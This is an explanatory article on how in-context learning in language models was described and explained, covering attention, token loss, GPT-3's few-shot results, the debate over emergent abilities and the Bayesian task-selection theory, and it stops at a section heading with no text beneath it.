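# How in-context learning was described and explained, from GPT-3 to 2026

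## How a language model uses its prompt

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to do better at a task because of its prompt, the text it is given to continue, without any change to the model itself. A model that misclassifies a restaurant review when the prompt contains only that review may classify it correctly when three correctly labeled reviews come before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the ability its name and its best-known description. Researchers have since explained it as a kind of Bayesian inference, as the work of particular components inside the network, and as gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, carried out inside a network whose training has ended. Understanding these explanations requires some knowledge of how a language model gets from a prompt to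 a prediction.

### Tokens, pretraining and weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one continuation from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

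A language model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Their training text of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

A language model turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies and adds by are its weights, or parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out more or less random and acquire useful values in pretraining. A training program runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. This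 procedure is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of those directions, one entry per weight. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. The weights stay fixed after training ends. Companies usually train a model further before they offer it to the public as an assistant, but Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 after pretraining alone.

### How attention moves information

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (12,288 in GPT-3). A series of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position separately.

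Both parts add their results to the existing vector. The running sum at each position is called the "residual stream". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the whole computation as a sequence of such additions, followed by a final transformation that turns the resulting vector into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, for a total of 9,216.

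Because a feed-forward block handles one position at a time, an example at the top of a prompt can influence the answer at the bottom only if some attention head carries information between them. The feed-forward blocks may then process that information, but the need for attention to move it explains why so many researchers looking for a mechanism started with the heads.

A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, using three matrices of weights that it acquired in pretraining. The *query* encodes what sort of information would be useful at the current position. The *key* encodes what sort of information a position holds, and the *value* is the content that the head will pass on if the key fits. The head compares the current query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, converts the results into proportions that add up to 1, and outputs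 the average of the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row. The product $QK^{T}$ contains a matching score for every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. Softmax turns each row of scores into proportions by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. If a text has three positions and the scaled scores for the last one are 2, 0 and 0, the proportions are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head's output then consists mostly of the value from the first position. In a language model, the scores for later positions count as minus infinity, which makes their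 proportions zero, so a prediction can depend only on the text before it.

The three matrices are part of the model's weights and do not change after training, but the head recalculates the proportions for every prompt. A fixed network can therefore respond quite differently to the same sentence when different text precedes it. This is uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about what a pretrained network computes when the preceding text consists of examples.

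### Token loss

The basic score for a prediction is the token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69 nats, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. Halving the probability always adds 0.69 nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every prediction.

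Pretraining reduces this loss, averaged over the training text. Kaplan and colleagues mostly report an average over a window of 1,024 tokens, but in some places they give the loss at particular positions in the window. The average measures how well the model predicts text overall, while the loss at each position shows whether its predictions improve as the preceding text gets longer.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that extra context never increases the average uncertainty about the next token if the statistics of the text source stay the same throughout. An ideal predictor would therefore do no worse on average with more context, but a real model might. How far a real model's loss falls between the beginning of a text and a later point has to be measured, and one standard measure of in-context learning is a difference of this kind.

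### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

A model that only predicts tokens can still classify things, provided that someone writes the task as a text with its last word missing. Take this prompt:

> Cold soup, and a waiter to match. → negative

> We are already planning our next visit. → positive

> I asked for my money back. → negative

> The best meal I have had all year. →

The first three lines are demonstrations, worked examples that pair an input with its output. The fourth line is the query. The experimenter gets an answer by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the answer counts as "positive", which is correct. Brown and colleagues used this kind of comparison to score their multiple-choice tasks. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formalizes it by defining the prediction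 as the answer, from a set of candidates, that scores highest when the model conditions on both the demonstrations and the query.

Few-shot prompting gives the model several demonstrations. Zero-shot prompting gives it none, so the prompt contains only the query and usually an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" Brown and colleagues also tested prompts with a single demonstration. Their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens.

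The prompt above contains no instruction and doesn't name the task, but its demonstrations provide several kinds of information. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab separates this information into the kind of input (here, restaurant reviews), the set of possible outputs, the format, and the mapping from inputs to outputs. An experimenter can change one of these without changing the others, for instance by keeping the reviews and arrows but assigning the labels at random.

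Before GPT-3, the usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a task was fine-tuning, which continues the gradient descent used in pretraining on labelled examples of the task. Brown and colleagues wrote that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a model fine-tuned to classify reviews will keep doing so without any demonstrations in its prompt. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes the text. If the three demonstrations are removed and the model is run on the query alone, its output will be the same as if it had never processed them.

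People in machine learning found this odd because researchers had trained earlier networks specifically to learn from examples in their input, but nobody had trained GPT-3 to do so. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the puzzle as a mismatch between how GPT-3 was trained, which was to predict the next token in internet text, and how people then used it.

### Ablation, and the choice of a model to study

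To find out which parts of a network matter for some ability, researchers use ablation, which means disabling a part and seeing what the network can no longer do. The simplest form multiplies an attention head's output by zero before it joins the residual stream. This leaves the learned weights unchanged, as *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) notes of its own procedure, so the experimenter can restore the head at any time.

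Replacing a head's output with zeros could hurt the network's performance simply because the rest of the network may never have received zeros from that head in training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) therefore replace the output with its average over a large set of prompts, a variant called mean ablation. They report that their findings also hold under other methods.

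An ablation needs a comparison, because removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on predicting artificial token sequences whose structure they could pick up only from the prompt. Disabling all the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance. A third, with 3 billion, did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads lowered accuracy slightly or hardly at all. The induction heads were therefore necessary for this task in the two smaller models and important in the third. The experiment did not test whether they are necessary for other tasks, such as classifying restaurant reviews. An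 ablation also does not show by itself what a head computes, which requires other evidence, such as a record of the positions the head draws on.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of method. Some researchers study models already pretrained on ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 such models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. These models show the in-context learning that researchers originally wanted to explain. But the researchers did not choose the training text and often cannot tell whether a supposedly new task appeared in it thousands of times.

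Other researchers train a small network from scratch for the experiment. The Stanford group trained both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on GINC, a synthetic dataset whose hidden structure they had designed. With this approach, researchers know exactly what was in the training data, and they can change it and train the network again. It is less certain how far the results apply to large models, because a small network trained on invented strings may solve its problem in a way that a large model trained on web pages does not. A mechanism found in the small network is a good hypothesis about the large one, but researchers still need to test it there.

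### Description, measure and explanation

Before researchers can explain what produces a phenomenon, they have to describe it and find a way to measure it, a step that philosophers of science discuss as the characterization of phenomena. Researchers have described in-context learning in more than one way, and each description came with its own measure. Brown and colleagues described it as picking up a task from an instruction or a few demonstrations, and measured it mainly by accuracy on test questions. They deliberately left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognizes one it met in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described it as the fall in token loss along a text, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Jurafsky and Martin's definition covers both, since it includes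 any learning from a prompt that improves performance or reduces some loss without updating the weights. Researchers built and tested their explanations against these measures, which raises the question of how far the description a group began with decided which explanations they looked for and which tests they thought to run.

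## The GPT-3 paper and few-shot accuracy

Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as a case of meta-learning, or learning to learn, which researchers had studied in much smaller networks for decades. In meta-learning, a slow outer process adjusts a network over many tasks, and a fast inner process adapts it to the current task. In one branch of this research, the inner process works only through the network's activations, without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues considered that branch the most similar to their use of prompts.

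### Networks that learn with fixed weights

In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed some of their activations back in at the next step. This feedback lets the network remember earlier steps without changing its weights. They trained the network on many functions, rather than the usual single function, and gave it a run of examples of each. At every step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one.

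In the simplest experiment, the functions were the 16 Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND and exclusive or. The training data presented 100 functions in random order, with 256 examples each. After training, an LSTM network's error jumped whenever the function changed and fell again within about ten examples. A larger LSTM did the same for quadratic functions of two variables, but needed 30 to 35 examples for each. The other recurrent designs the group tried were less successful.

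Younger and colleagues also looked at what the networks stored. The Boolean network had given each of the 16 functions its own binary code across four memory cells, so it apparently learned a "new" function by working out which of the 16 familiar ones had produced the examples. The network trained on quadratic functions stored continuous values in its cells, as one would expect if it was estimating a function from infinitely many possibilities. The error falls with more examples in both networks, so error alone would not distinguish these two ways of learning.

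*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. A recurrent network received each new observation along with its own last action and the resulting reward. A slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the network's weights across many randomly generated problems. The network's activations carried over between attempts at the same problem and were reset only when the problem changed.

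One set of problems consisted of slot machines with several arms and unknown odds, where a player has to try out the arms but also settle on a good one in time. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned an average reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for this kind of problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it caught up. The network could therefore carry out a good learning procedure with fixed weights, but the slow training had not produced one.

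Both groups designed their training problems to require learning within the sequence, whereas text from the internet merely happens to contain tasks.

### Prompting in GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from about 8 million web documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that such text demonstrates tasks by accident, as when a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform these tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

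To test this, they wrote prompts that would make the desired output a likely continuation. For summaries, they followed a news article with "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a summary online. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Leaving out the hint lowered the average score from 21.4 to 15.0. The hint clearly changed the model's output, but the summaries were poor, scoring barely above three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0).

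For translation, the prompt contained several pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with an unfinished pair. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from English into French. From French into English it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Radford and colleagues still called their result surprising, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. They also began their question-answering prompts with example questions and answers, to show that the answers should be short.

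The translation and question-answering prompts were few-shot prompts by Brown and colleagues' later definitions. Radford and colleagues called their work on all the tasks "zero-shot" because they had not changed the model's weights for any of them. They did not compare prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, and Brown and colleagues saw doing so systematically as their own addition.

### In-context learning as an inner loop

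Brown and colleagues limited "zero-shot" to prompts without demonstrations and otherwise replaced it with terms borrowed from meta-learning. They called pretraining the outer loop, in which the model acquires a broad range of skills and learns to recognize patterns. They called in-context learning the inner loop, in which the model uses those skills to adapt to or recognize the task in its prompt while processing a single sequence.

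The GPT-3 paper also uses "in-context learning" for the method of specifying a task through a model's input and, when describing the experiments, for the few-shot condition itself. A model that translates a sentence because its prompt contains the words "Translate English to French", without any examples, is doing in-context learning in every sense except the last.

The experiment compared eight models of the same general design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Only the largest is usually called GPT-3. For each test question, the experimenters drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training examples. A model's weights are the same whether it gets many demonstrations, one or none, so any systematic difference in its accuracy must come from the prompt. The difference between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy is the paper's main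 evidence of in-context learning.

### What the demonstrations added

GPT-3 had to answer TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, without looking anything up. It got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters had scored 50.1% under the same restriction, and a fine-tuned system that could search Wikipedia had scored 68.0%. Demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy much more on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, from 14.4% to 41.5%.

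The demonstrations used different questions and answers from the test items, so GPT-3 presumably already had the facts it needed in its weights. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of the training text, and that the demonstrations helped GPT-3 adapt to them. If so, the gain of 27 percentage points on WebQuestions came mostly from learning what kind of answer to give.

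In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing, so the model may give high probability to a sensible but longer continuation. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages with a blank at the end and gave several solved examples. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 86.4%, from 76.2% in the zero-shot setting. With only one solved example it was 72.5%, perhaps because a single example does not establish the pattern. The zero-shot prompts had no blanks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the examples from that of the new format.

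Demonstrations did not always help. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4% with no demonstrations, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with many. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, no better than guessing. The researchers tried several phrasings of that task, and none worked well.

Brown and colleagues invented five word puzzles to test whether GPT-3 could learn an unfamiliar task. Each puzzle distorts a common English word, and the model has to restore it. With 100 demonstrations, GPT-3 restored 66.9% of words with symbols inserted between the letters and 38.6% of words whose letters had been cycled. It solved 40.2% of the easier anagrams and 15.1% of the harder ones, but almost none of the reversed words. The table below uses the results from the paper's own table, where the few-shot figures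 differ slightly from those given here.

| Puzzle | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Letters cycled | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
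| Letters reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Brown and colleagues took these results as a sign that GPT-3 learns the puzzles from the prompt. It could hardly solve them without demonstrations, and such artificial puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training text, though the researchers could not rule this out. They searched the training data for overlaps with the reversed words and anagrams, and found mostly trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak". This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorized the answers, but weaker evidence that the puzzles were new to it, because people post anagrams and word games online, and a search for the test items would miss similar puzzles that used other words.

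By contrast, GPT-3 failed on the reversed words, even though reversal is probably the easiest of the five rules to describe and 100 examples should make it obvious. A plausible reason is that GPT-3 receives words as tokens, which often contain several letters, so it has no direct access to the spelling. Few-shot accuracy therefore depends both on whether the model has worked out what the task is and on whether it can carry it out, and a low score does not show which of the two went wrong.

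### A gap that grows with size

Brown and colleagues averaged scores on 42 benchmarks and found that zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, while few-shot accuracy rose faster. They suggested that larger models are perhaps better meta-learners. They also warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

The widening gap could have a less interesting cause. Demonstrations will not help a small model that cannot do a task at all, however well it can read a prompt, so its gap will be zero. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model smaller than GPT-3 scored almost exactly at chance with or without demonstrations. A task of this kind widens the average gap once a model is large enough to do it.

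Some individual results do support the suggestion that larger models make better use of demonstrations. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by ten. On the inserted-symbol puzzle, Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of demonstrations, and the curves were steeper for larger models. These curves are more direct evidence than the average because they show how accuracy on a single task changes as demonstrations are added.

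In arithmetic, size mattered more than demonstrations. Even without any, GPT-3 did considerably better than all the smaller models did with them.

### Learning a task or recognizing one

These accuracies don't settle whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognizes one it already knows. Researchers now often call the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition. Brown and colleagues left the question open in a footnote to their definition and returned to it in their discussion of GPT-3's limitations.

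"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" described a spectrum of what GPT-3 might be doing when a prompt contains examples. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model has seen the task in a different format, or it knows a general task such as question answering and adapts to a particular style of it. At the far end, it learns a new skill from the prompt. The paper suggested that GPT-3's place on the spectrum might vary from task to task. Translation must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to teach a language. Unscrambling words and using a made-up word after reading its definition seemed the most likely to be learned from the prompt.

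Accuracy doesn't show where a task falls on this spectrum. Suppose one model learned in pretraining to tell good restaurant reviews from bad ones and uses the demonstrations only to identify the task, while another infers the rule from the demonstrations. Both could classify 90% of new reviews correctly. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs prompts that the two models would answer differently, such as ones with deliberately wrong labels. Brown and colleagues did not run such an experiment in 2020, and called understanding how few-shot learning works "an important unexplored direction for future research".

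To check whether GPT-3 could have memorized the answers to arithmetic problems, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions from the test. The search found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers. But it may not have learned to calculate from the demonstrations in the prompt. It could do a fair amount of arithmetic without them, so it must have acquired at least part of the skill in pretraining.

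### Whether anyone expected it

Brown and colleagues wrote about in-context learning more as a prediction that had come true, though later descriptions often call it surprising. Earlier research had found that the average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow. Because in-context learning depends on skills stored in the weights, Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that it would also improve strongly with scale, and they describe GPT-3 as a test of this hypothesis. The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains, and Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models. Radford's demonstration must have come before GPT-3 if it informed the hypothesis.

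Accuracy also rose mostly smoothly with model size. It rose steadily on TriviaQA and generally increased on the word puzzles. Arithmetic was the main exception. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and everything harder less than 10% of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved all the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions. Brown and colleagues called this a significant jump. They had trained no model between these two sizes, so they could not see how sudden the change was.

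A year later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) described in-context learning as an emergent property that nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. It is true that nobody had specifically trained for it, but the claim that nobody had anticipated it is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Radford and colleagues had speculated in the GPT-2 paper that large models would learn to infer tasks from text, and Brown and colleagues had undertaken GPT-3's very expensive training run in the hope of further gains. Neither group claimed to have predicted which tasks a model of a given size could do.

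Bommasani and colleagues used "emergent" for behavior that arises from training without anyone building it in. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues instead called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. An ability that grows smoothly with model size could still be emergent in the first sense.

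On an emergent task, few-shot accuracy stays at the level of guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that accuracy on a modular arithmetic task began to climb suddenly once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists word unscrambling among Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence, but Brown and colleagues had reported generally smooth improvement on their own puzzles of that type. Whether a task looks emergent seems to depend partly on the exact test and the models compared.

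### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and that the chances are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^{10}$$

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The model improves by the same amount at each step, but on a graph of accuracy it seems unable to do the task and then suddenly able. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the effect is stronger if researchers test only a few model sizes, because the graph then lacks the points in between. GPT-3's arithmetic tests had both features, since an answer counted only if every digit was right and the largest model was 13 times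 the size of the second largest.

Small test sets can hide slight ability. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions, just like a model that cannot do the task at all. A large enough test set would reveal the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks for image tasks through their choice of metric. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose that way.

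Berti and colleagues made this objection in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate. They argue that changing the metric does not make emergence "evaporate", as Schaeffer and colleagues had put it, and point to discontinuities that remain in modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements and some translation tasks. They also question the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, show no emergence. That criterion counts an ability as emergent only if the total range of a model family's scores is very large relative to the median difference between them.

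Du and colleagues objected to the smooth metrics in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The probability that a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question can rise while the model gets no better at choosing, because the probability of the wrong options may rise too. Another smooth metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, which is half as much, even though neither model uses the content of the questions.

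Du and colleagues also plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, and found that some abilities still had a threshold under continuous metrics. They therefore proposed to call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This has an advantage over Wei and colleagues' definition, which used model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach a lower loss than a larger one trained on little. It also keeps the threshold, which Schaeffer and colleagues had disputed.

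Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for an answer with nine of ten digits right, so for that person the sharp rise in accuracy is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric must also reflect whether a model has mastered the task. Someone forecasting the next model's performance needs to know whether the rise is predictable. If $p$ rises smoothly and its trend is known, one can calculate in advance when $p^{10}$ will rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against the claim that sharp rises cannot be predicted than against the claim that they happen.

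Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as divided over how unpredictable such jumps are, and unable to tell yet whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Its example is adding large numbers, which models got sharply better at once people prompted them to work step by step. Extrapolating from scores with the older prompts would not have predicted that improvement under any metric. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook-style survey from October 2026, still gives Wei and colleagues' definition but notes that others dispute the suddenness. The experiments in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* fit a sudden transition, but cover too few models to decide the question.

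This dispute is mostly about particular tasks tested with few-shot prompts, and less about whether in-context learning itself appears suddenly. In 2024, Lu and colleagues argued that the supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. On this account, a larger model seems to gain a new ability because it makes better use of the demonstrations, as Brown and colleagues had suggested. That would make emergence less mysterious, but it does not explain how a model uses demonstrations.

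## The theory that a prompt selects a task already learned

Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognizes one it learned in pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that it often only recognizes the task, and that demonstrations mainly serve to locate the task among those already learned. If so, a well-worded prompt without demonstrations should also work.

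They tried this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two GPT-3 models OpenAI offered to the public. OpenAI had not published their sizes, but Reynolds and McDonell assumed they had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
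| "French:" before the source, "English:" after it | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Same | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Same | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Sentence announcing a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt format using the two language names, each followed by a colon, scored higher without demonstrations than the original format did with ten. Adding ten demonstrations to the colon format raised its score by only 0.1 points. A single demonstration lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 had treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its meaning carried over into the translation.

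This is one task, and a favorable one, since Brown and colleagues already thought that the ability to translate must come from pretraining. They had also reported a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 demonstrations, higher than anything in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not try to reproduce that score because of limits on OpenAI's service. Their result still weakens the GPT-3 paper's main measure. If zero-shot accuracy depends this much on wording, part of the gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy comes from poor zero-shot prompts.

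### Documents with a hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a mathematical theory from the idea that a prompt locates a task the model has already learned. Like Brown and colleagues, they described in-context learning as performing a task after a few input-output examples. They measured it by how often the model's most probable answer was right.

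The theory assumes that each training document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that determines the statistics of the whole document. Biographies on Wikipedia, for example, usually go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Xie and colleagues represent each concept by a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of hidden states and emits a token at each step. In a biography, "name" and "nationality" could be hidden states, and "Einstein" and "German" the tokens they emit. The next state is chosen at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and are set by the concept. They generate each document by drawing a concept at random and running its hidden Markov model, so the text as a whole is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

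To predict such text well, a model has to use the earlier part of a document to infer its concept. Suppose that a model has learned to predict the text perfectly. Its answer to a prompt then has to be

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

With a finite number of concepts, the integral is a sum. The first factor is the right prediction if the concept is known. The second is the concept's posterior probability, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to its prior probability (how common it is among the training documents) times the probability of the prompt under that concept. The model's answer is therefore an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concepts' posterior probabilities. A prompt selects a task when its demonstrations put nearly all the weight on one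 concept, so that the model answers as that concept requires.

### A worked example with reversed labels

Suppose there are only two concepts for labeled restaurant reviews. In one, "positive" and "negative" have their ordinary meanings, and in the other they are swapped. The ordinary concept has a prior probability of 0.99 and the swapped one 0.01. Reviews can be ambiguous, so each concept gives a probability of 0.8 to the label that fits it and 0.2 to the other label. The label in a demonstration is then four times as probable under the concept it fits as under the other concept.

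The odds for reversal start at 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, and each reversed demonstration multiplies them by 4. The last column gives the formula's result for a new review.

| Reversed demonstrations | Odds for reversal | Posterior probability of reversal | Probability of the reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
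| 4 | 2.6 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The first prediction is that a model given consistently reversed labels will give ordinary answers at first and then switch to reversed ones, in this example at the fourth demonstration. The switch should come later for rarer mappings. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 for reversal, the switch would take seven demonstrations.

The second prediction is that the model should mostly give ordinary answers when labels are assigned by coin toss. Each demonstration is then as likely to divide the odds by 4 as to multiply them by 4, so the logarithm of the odds stays at its starting value on average. A classifier trained from scratch on the same demonstrations could only guess. Some prompts with random labels will still mislead the model, because the odds pass 1 whenever reversed labels outnumber ordinary ones by at least four. This happens by chance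 in 6% of prompts with four demonstrations and 23% of prompts with 16. Random labels should therefore reduce accuracy somewhat even if the model only selects a task it has already learned.

The example assumes that the task is to judge reviews. In a real prompt, the model also has to infer the task, and according to the Stanford AI Lab post, the inputs, the set of labels and the format are all evidence for it. Random labels remove only the evidence about how inputs and labels correspond. Researchers have since tested pretrained models with random and reversed labels, and the results depend partly on the model's size.

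### Why prompts are odd documents

A list of demonstrations, such as "Albert Einstein was German" followed on a new line by "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", jumps from a nationality to a new name, where a biography would go on to an occupation. Such a jump is improbable under the right concept and may be less improbable under a wrong one, so it can count as evidence for the wrong concept.

Xie and colleagues prove that selection still works if the right concept is distinguishable from all the others. The signal against a wrong concept is how much worse, on average, it predicts the tokens inside one demonstration than the right concept does. Distinguishability requires this signal, for every wrong concept, to be larger than a bound on the error that the start of a demonstration and the jump before it can introduce. When this holds, each further demonstration shrinks the relative weight of every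 wrong concept by some factor on average, as the reversed labels did to the ordinary concept above. As the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one.

Longer demonstrations contain more tokens per jump, which makes the condition easier to meet. The inputs therefore help to identify the task, as does their pairing with outputs. Confusing a wrong concept with the right one does little harm if the two are too similar to satisfy the condition. Under some further assumptions, Xie and colleagues show that the extra error then has an upper bound roughly inversely proportional to the length of the demonstrations.

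The proof assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in the training text and that the model fits that text perfectly. Its main result applies only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. No real model fits its training text perfectly, so Xie and colleagues trained several models to test whether the conclusions still held.

### The GINC experiments

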